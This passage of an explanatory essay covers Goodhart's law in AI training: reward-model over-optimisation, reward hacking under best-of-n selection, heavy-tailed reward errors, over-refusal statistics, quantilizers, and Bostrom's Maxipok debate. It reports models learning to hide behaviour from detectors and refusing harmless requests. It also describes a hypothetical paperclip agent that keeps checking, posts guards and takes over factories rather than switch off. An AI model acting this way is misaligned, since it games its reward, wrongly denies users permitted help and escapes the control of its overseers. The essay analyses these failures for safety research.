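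Developers can also pause training, collect fresh comparisons of the language model's current answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but only slightly after the third, and some remained after the fourth whatever they tried. Keeping the comparisons from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates also corrected the reward model, but when it learned only from numerical scores, the language model over-optimised against each new version within 200 training steps. The reward model was more resistant to over-optimisation when it also learned from an expert model's written comments.

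Best-of-n selection has the same problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model its performance eventually suffers when n is large, although a well-chosen n can be optimal under strict conditions. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that turn images and instructions into actions, where a larger n increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic.

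One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer unlike those the reward model was trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-n selection rose and then fell as n grew, while selection with this penalty kept improving. The penalty treats unfamiliarity as a sign of error, so it can also rule out an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

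### A geometric explanation and a rule for stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall as an AI agent optimises a proxy. The paper describes the agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Optimising the proxy moves the agent in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

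Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy is the number of rooms it cleans per hour, y, and its true reward is y − x, where x is the number of things it breaks. The angle between the two is 45 degrees. The robot starts out idle and can clean at most two rooms an hour. It can clean the first room without breaking anything, but it breaks one thing for each extra half room.

| Stage | Rooms cleaned (y) | Breakages (x) | True reward (y − x) | Gain in proxy per unit of distance |
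|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reaches the limit of careful cleaning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the maximum speed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses the quantity in the last column. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ (with the proxy scaled to length 1). Here θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71, so the robot stops at one room an hour, which is the best rate. But a designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20° would use a limit of 0.34, and the robot would go on to break things.

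A designer can also be too cautious. If each breakage mattered only 0.3 times as much as a room, the true reward would rise from 1 to 1.4 along the second stretch, and a designer who allowed for 45 degrees would miss that gain.

In simulations of small artificial worlds, the true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The rule also requires an upper bound on the angle, which somebody has to estimate from expert judgements or from how the proxy was learned. For a large language model, finding the path through the space of behaviours would also take a lot of computation.

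### When a penalty on distance fails

Developers commonly use a simpler brake. They train the language model to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times KL,$$

where λ sets the price of moving away from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments this penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

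*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors have a heavy tail. The argument relies on very rare answers with enormous scores. Suppose the new model copies the original, except that in 1/t of cases it gives an answer that scores above t. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, whatever t is. The table gives the resulting KL distance from the original model when the original's chance of exceeding t is 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when its scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.

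| Score of the rare answers (t) | Share of answers | KL distance with a heavy tail | KL distance with a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 500 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the new model can raise its average reward by a given amount with less change from the original if it favours rarer, more extreme answers. Its average reward can therefore become arbitrarily high while the model stays almost identical to the original. If the high scores are errors, its answers are on average no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty on distance from the original lets true quality grow without limit.

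Whether this happens in practice depends on real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Using the best of these strings in 1% of answers would have required a KL distance of about 13 for a tiny gain. The proof shows only that a harmful solution exists, and training might never find it. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that reward errors are independent of quality, and other sources of reward, such as profits, could well have heavy tails. A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure, which is an argument for rewarding the predicted probability instead of r.

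### Refusing harmless requests

A reward can also include a prediction of harm. Suppose developers score a useful answer at 1, minus 100 times the predicted probability that it will help someone do harm, and score every refusal at 0, even if refusing causes harm. The model then does best by refusing whenever the predicted probability exceeds 1%. Killing a Python process just means stopping a computer program, but if the word "kill" leads the harm predictor to assign a probability of 3% to an answer about how to do it, the model learns to refuse the question.

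That question comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023 to measure this behaviour, known as over-refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its default safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them. The requests were written to resemble dangerous ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users met a refusal.

Developers also run separate classifiers that block a request or an answer when the predicted harm is too high. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to get round its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, so by the company's own figures, over-refusal by such classifiers has become rare.

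Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, it refuses about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one it could stop. Those refusals are justified if helping with the dangerous request would do more than 50 times the harm of a needless refusal. That is plausible for weapons that could kill thousands and much less so for rude jokes, so a single threshold can't be right for both.

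A chatbot can also become uselessly cautious without any safety rule, as Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment shows with a Llama-based reward model. The reward model's training data contained no special penalty for harm. Training against a detector's score can also teach a model to hide the behaviour the detector is meant to find instead of stopping it.

### An agent that only wants to be sure

So far the predicted event has been a person's approval. A more capable agent might instead act on its own prediction that it will succeed at a task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent would never have a reason to stop, even if the task were modest.

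His example is an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Even after making them, it would not be completely certain that it had succeeded, because a sensible agent is never completely certain of anything. It might have miscounted, or its cameras might be faulty. It could make success slightly more probable by counting again, getting better cameras, building a backup factory or posting guards to keep people from interfering. Since nothing else matters to the agent, it would keep taking such steps rather than switch itself off, however small the improvement, even though its goal is limited to one million paperclips.

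The arithmetic resembles that of the nuclear planners, who assigned further weapons to a target for ever smaller gains. Suppose each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt:

| Checks so far | Probability of success | Gain from the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.009 points |

Penalising the agent for effort can make it stop checking. If the penalty for each check equals 0.1 points of probability, the agent makes one check and stops. But the agent is safe only if the penalty covers every kind of damage it might do. An agent penalised for using electricity but not for harming bystanders will still choose a way of becoming more certain that uses little electricity but harms them, as we would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing features.

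Another reply, which Bostrom anticipated, is to ask only for a good enough probability, such as 95%. An agent with this target may stop at 95%, but the target doesn't restrict how it gets there. Taking over every factory in the country also gives a probability above 95%, so whether the agent does something reasonable depends on which plan it happens to consider first.

The strongest objection is that people may never build such an agent. Today's language models learn from human writing and from training on many tasks, most of which end, and nobody gives them one fixed goal and a rule for maximising its probability. They can abandon a task too early as well as pursue it too far. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which is conditional, but we can't predict from the argument alone how a particular system will behave. The argument applies to the extent that training rewards only success,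 without penalising time or side effects.

### Quantilizers

A different response is to change how the agent chooses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, introduced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor in a notice titled *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, which it does without considering whether it will cause a crash. Taylor's alternative is an agent called a quantilizer.

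A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent human trader might take, with their usual frequencies. It ranks these actions by predicted success, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one at random in proportion to the usual frequencies.

This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as usual. An action outside the top fraction has no chance of selection, and one inside it becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. If P(a) is the usual probability of action a and its harm is never negative, it follows that

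$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,\text{harm}(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{usual expected harm}.$$

For q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times its normal level. If the trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds without a description of the harm, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of.

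*explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, presents q as a way to trade effectiveness against risk. If predicted success follows a normal curve, the exchange gets steadily worse:

| Fraction q | Average predicted success, in standard deviations above normal | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 times normal |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 times normal |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 times normal |
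| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1,000 times normal |

Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n that the model wrote, so selection makes it at most n times as likely as before. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore limits expected harm to 100 times its normal level. The curves in the experiments can still fall, because a limit of 1,000 times normal doesn't protect against faults that already appear in one answer out of a hundred.

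A quantilizer's bound can fail to help if the trusted distribution is not very safe to begin with, because the bound is a multiple of that distribution's harm. If a human trader does something disastrous once in 100 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do it every time.

Repetition weakens the bound too. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster per decision has a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions. If an agent quantilizes each step of a three-step plan separately, the bound for the whole plan is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million times normal. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the bound at 100 times normal, but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

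The bound also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it and however often. One trader who sells a falling share does little damage, but if thousands of quantilizers learn from the same traders and all sell at once, they could cause a crash that appears nowhere in the trusted distribution, much as banks that share a risk limit can.

A quantilizer is little use for tasks that people almost never accomplish. Suppose that one action in a million solves a problem, while one in 10,000 only looks like a solution but gets a higher predicted score. With q = 0.01, the agent picks a false solution 1% of the time and a real one 0.01% of the time. Lowering q to 0.0001 makes every choice a false solution. Quantilizing can make an agent somewhat better than the people it imitates, but the largest gains from AI would come from actions that those people would hardly ever take.

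Experience with milder selection is still limited. The study of vision-language-action models tested a related method that picked randomly from 75 candidate actions, with better odds for higher-scoring ones. It helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations under every type of error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results for language models, where tuning the strength of selection clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n. This tuning requires some measure of true quality for at least a sample of answers.

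## Minimising the probability of existential catastrophe

Bostrom proposes that anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok. He defines existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. A permanent and miserable world dictatorship would therefore count even if nobody died.

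### Why Bostrom puts survival first

Bostrom's reasons go back to *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argues that every year of delay in developing technology loses a great deal of good, because very advanced technology could let a vast population live happily across the reachable universe. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care more about the probability that humanity eventually settles space than about how soon it does. If the future would last a billion years, all equally good, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that value, as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years.

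By 2013 Bostrom had widened the goal from settling space to reaching any "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He argued that such a catastrophe would lose so much expected value that reducing the risk should dominate other impartial concerns. But he offered Maxipok, the principle of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, only as a rule of thumb.

The step from expected value to Maxipok needs one more assumption. Let P be the probability of an OK outcome and K the average value of the OK outcomes. If a catastrophe leaves the future worth nothing, then

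$$\text{expected value} = P \times K.$$

If nobody can change K, the action that raises P the most also raises expected value the most. Nobody could change K if every future were either nearly worthless or very good, and the very good ones were roughly equal in value. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and in *Against Maxipok* (2026) they reject both it and the rule.

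### A world government that prevents extinction

Their main example is set in a future where small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. Someone who follows Maxipok supports the government, because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. But if the full value of the future is 1, expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

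*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the full paper behind the summary, separates the two effects. If b is doing nothing useful and x is the action, the change in expected value is

$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term, 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The total is −0.04, but Maxipok includes only the first term. The government would be worth having if the original risk were above 5%.

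The result depends on the loss being certain. Suppose that the government has a 5% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny that destroys everything of value, and otherwise does no harm:

| Option | Probability of an OK outcome | Value if OK | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Government with a certain 5% loss | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Government with a 5% chance of total loss | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

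The two governments have the same expected value, but someone following Maxipok would favour the first and rule out the second. The disagreement is about moderate, lasting losses, because Maxipok already includes the risk that a world government becomes a disaster.

The example also leaves out later centuries. If terrorists would pose the same 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, the chance of surviving all six without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94%. A government that removed the risk in each century would then be the better choice, provided that nearly all the value of the future lies beyond those centuries.

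### How much surviving futures differ

Bostrom defends the two-group assumption by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an economic version of this argument. People's wants for themselves are easier to satisfy than their moral goals, so extremely rich people who cared even slightly about doing good might eventually spend almost everything on it. But they might have other wants that can never be fully satisfied, such as being richer than everyone else, or they might build endless temples to a god. An immortal dictator could also refuse to hear any moral argument that might change his mind.

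Surviving futures could also be about equally good if there is a low limit to how good a future can be. A peaceful society of a hundred billion free and happy people already seems close to the best we can imagine. But there doesn't seem to be a similar limit to how bad a future can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as this utopia is good. Anyone who gave such a future a probability above one in 10²² would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation. A low limit on goodness therefore supports Maxipok only if badness is limited too.

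Another argument is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use, which would make any future that misses it nearly worthless by comparison. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this argument, which is reasonable because a twofold difference between remembered experiences is weak evidence about whether uses of the universe's resources could differ in value a thousandfold.

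*Against Maxipok* argues that the two-group assumption fails even if the argument for it is right, because different factions may control different parts of space. If one faction uses its share in the best way and the rest waste theirs, the future could have any value between nothing and the maximum, depending on the size of that faction's share. A comment under the paper objects that dividing space among a vast number of factions would make nearly all surviving futures equally good. If 10,000 factions each had an independent, even chance of using their equal shares well, the total would be between 49% and 51% of the maximum about 95% of the time. This supports Maxipok only if nobody can influence many factions at once. Raising every faction's chance from 50% to 51% would increase the expected value of the future by 2%, about twice as much as removing a 1% risk of extinction.

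Maxipok could also be right if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some choices may become permanent this century, and consider this at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it can store copies of itself and check them for changes. The distances between star systems may make them easy to defend, so the first division of space could last. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and by then have AI that made his rule permanent.

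These are possibilities, not forecasts based on a record. The same comment points out that an AI with fixed values would keep learning, which might change how it understood those values. Still, doubt about whether institutions can last is not enough to support Maxipok, because even a small chance of making something permanent gives people a way to change K. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest, for example, putting expiry dates in major treaties on space and the rights of digital beings, so that governments have to approve them again.

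### When a loss counts as a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar objection much earlier, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that the far future matters most but found no argument that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. He emailed his draft to Bostrom, who replied that becoming stuck for ever in a "radically suboptimal state" is already an existential catastrophe. Bostrom agreed that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. He also warned that weakening a principle can make it more certain to be correct, but that a principle reduced to doing what is best helps nobody decide.

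His reply covers large losses but not a loss of 5%. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) proposes defining an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and suggests 90% or 50% as reasonable thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 5% would cover that loss, but the world government would then count as a certain catastrophe. Maxipok would rule it out even if the alternative were a 90% risk of extinction, although expected value would be 0.95 with the government and 0.10 without it. Wherever the threshold is set, Maxipok treats losses just below it as harmless and losses just above it as no better than extinction.

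A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill and Assadi posted their summary, offers a better defence of Maxipok, suggesting that most changes that could permanently worsen the future would leave it with less than a tenth of its value. If so, Maxipok is rarely wrong. However, nobody has counted the cases where it is, and the claim is hard to test because none of these changes has happened yet.

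The same commenter argues that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter version, in which any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample is enough to refute that version. To justify abandoning the rule of thumb, critics would need to show that another rule usually leads to better choices, and they have only begun to do so.

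### A target that rivals can share

Maxipok may also make cooperation easier. Another commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. A shared aim of survival also leaves less room for claims that nobody could check. Under a broader rule, each government could claim that spreading its own ideology would make the future 5% better.

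This advantage is greatest when catastrophe means only extinction. If it also includes permanent dictatorship, rivals can accuse each other of planning one, and much of the disagreement about values returns. Those who agree on the target may also disagree about the means. For example, governments that all want to prevent extinction may still fight over who runs a world government.

### What unreliable estimates do to the rule

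Estimates of survival may be more reliable than estimates of how good the future will be if we survive. Extinction is easy to define and we can be confident it would last, but the effects of a new institution may be impossible to foresee. Beckstead concedes that most lasting changes to history are hard to predict, and says nobody could have foreseen the long-term influence of Jesus's life. He concludes that people who want to improve the future should consider broad measures such as better education and science.

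The correction for noisy estimates, used earlier for the suppliers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the true effects of world governments on the value of the future vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that estimates of them have a standard error of 20 points. The estimated 5% loss should then shrink to

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+20^2} \times 5\% \approx 0.05\%.$$

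A reliable reduction of one percentage point in extinction risk would easily outweigh that, and Maxipok would give the right answer. But nobody has observed a human extinction, so the one-point reduction is also an estimate. If true reductions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the estimates have a standard error of 1 point, the expected true reduction is only about 0.01 points, and the government looks harmful again. Although extinction is easier to define, Maxipok therefore has an advantage only if survival estimates are also better.

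*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. The first point is a serious problem for a rule about the far future. The second is weaker, because anyone who can check the record must belong to a species that has survived.

Forecasters can't learn much from their mistakes here either, because if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Other existential catastrophes could go unnoticed. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it.

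People don't always need a precise probability to follow Maxipok. They can see that stricter laboratory security lowers the risk of an engineered plague without knowing how large the risk is. But sometimes they disagree about which action lowers the risk. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's summary gives the example of AI, where one side wants to stop or slow development and the other wants to solve the safety problems before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Maxipok doesn't settle this disagreement, because each side believes it has already chosen the safer course.

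Large stakes make the optimiser's curse more dangerous. If estimates have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the best-looking of 1,000 projects that have no effect will appear to cut extinction risk by about 0.3 points on average. When the whole future is at stake, a reduction of that size would seem to justify enormous sacrifices. *Democratising Risk* warns of "response risk", the danger that existential-risk researchers will recommend measures that do more harm than good.

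Even if survival estimates are correct, raising the probability of survival may not be beneficial. A participant in the forum's *Discussion Thread* on these priorities thinks the future is probably, but not robustly, positive in value if civilisation survives, and is more confident in the value of improving that future. If the average surviving future were worse than nothing, raising the probability of survival would do harm.

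### Good reflective governance

In *Beyond Maxipok*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a second target to use alongside Maxipok. He argues that avoiding catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient for a great future, which would almost certainly come from a good process of reflection. He concludes that people should try to bring about what he calls good reflective governance, in which those in charge keep examining their values and correcting their mistakes. Such a system might last, as extinction would, because those in charge would have reason to hand power only to successors who reason at least as well.

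Under this target, the world government's effect on moral diversity counts directly against it. A government that discouraged dissent might never discover that it had the wrong values. Bostrom expresses a similar idea in his reply to Beckstead, where he says that a civilisation able to resolve moral uncertainty well is a promising point of agreement, so the two sides are closer than the dispute over Maxipok suggests.

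Good reflective governance is much harder to recognise than survival, though. Cotton-Barratt admits that we don't yet know what it requires, and a careful, reflective dictatorship could still settle on bad values. He therefore recommends encouraging honesty, cooperation and the search for truth for now, rather than committing to a particular version. Scoring reflective governance would bring back the problems of a proxy, because officials could raise the score by holding consultations and publishing ethical reviews without ever changing their minds.

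### An incomplete objective without a record

MacAskill and Assadi's argument shows that Maxipok is an incomplete objective, because it gives no weight to differences among OK outcomes. Their hypothetical world government would be a mistake even if every probability were exact and nobody had manipulated anything. The case against Maxipok is not yet an example of Goodhart's law in operation, since they don't cite any real organisation that pursued Maxipok and made the future worse.

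The theory of features missing from a proxy gives a reason to expect harm from optimising Maxipok hard. With Greaves's 50% threshold, a planner who followed Maxipok strictly would give up 49% of the future's value to cut the risk of catastrophe by one in a million. Early measures are unlikely to require such sacrifices, since tracking asteroids and securing laboratories cost little and take away few freedoms. The danger grows once these measures run out and the remaining ways to reduce risk involve surveillance or concentrated power. A would-be dictator could then exploit the rule by claiming that only his government can prevent extinction. A planner could refuse him if they treated Maxipok as a rule of thumb, as Bostrom suggests, but not if they were bound to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe.
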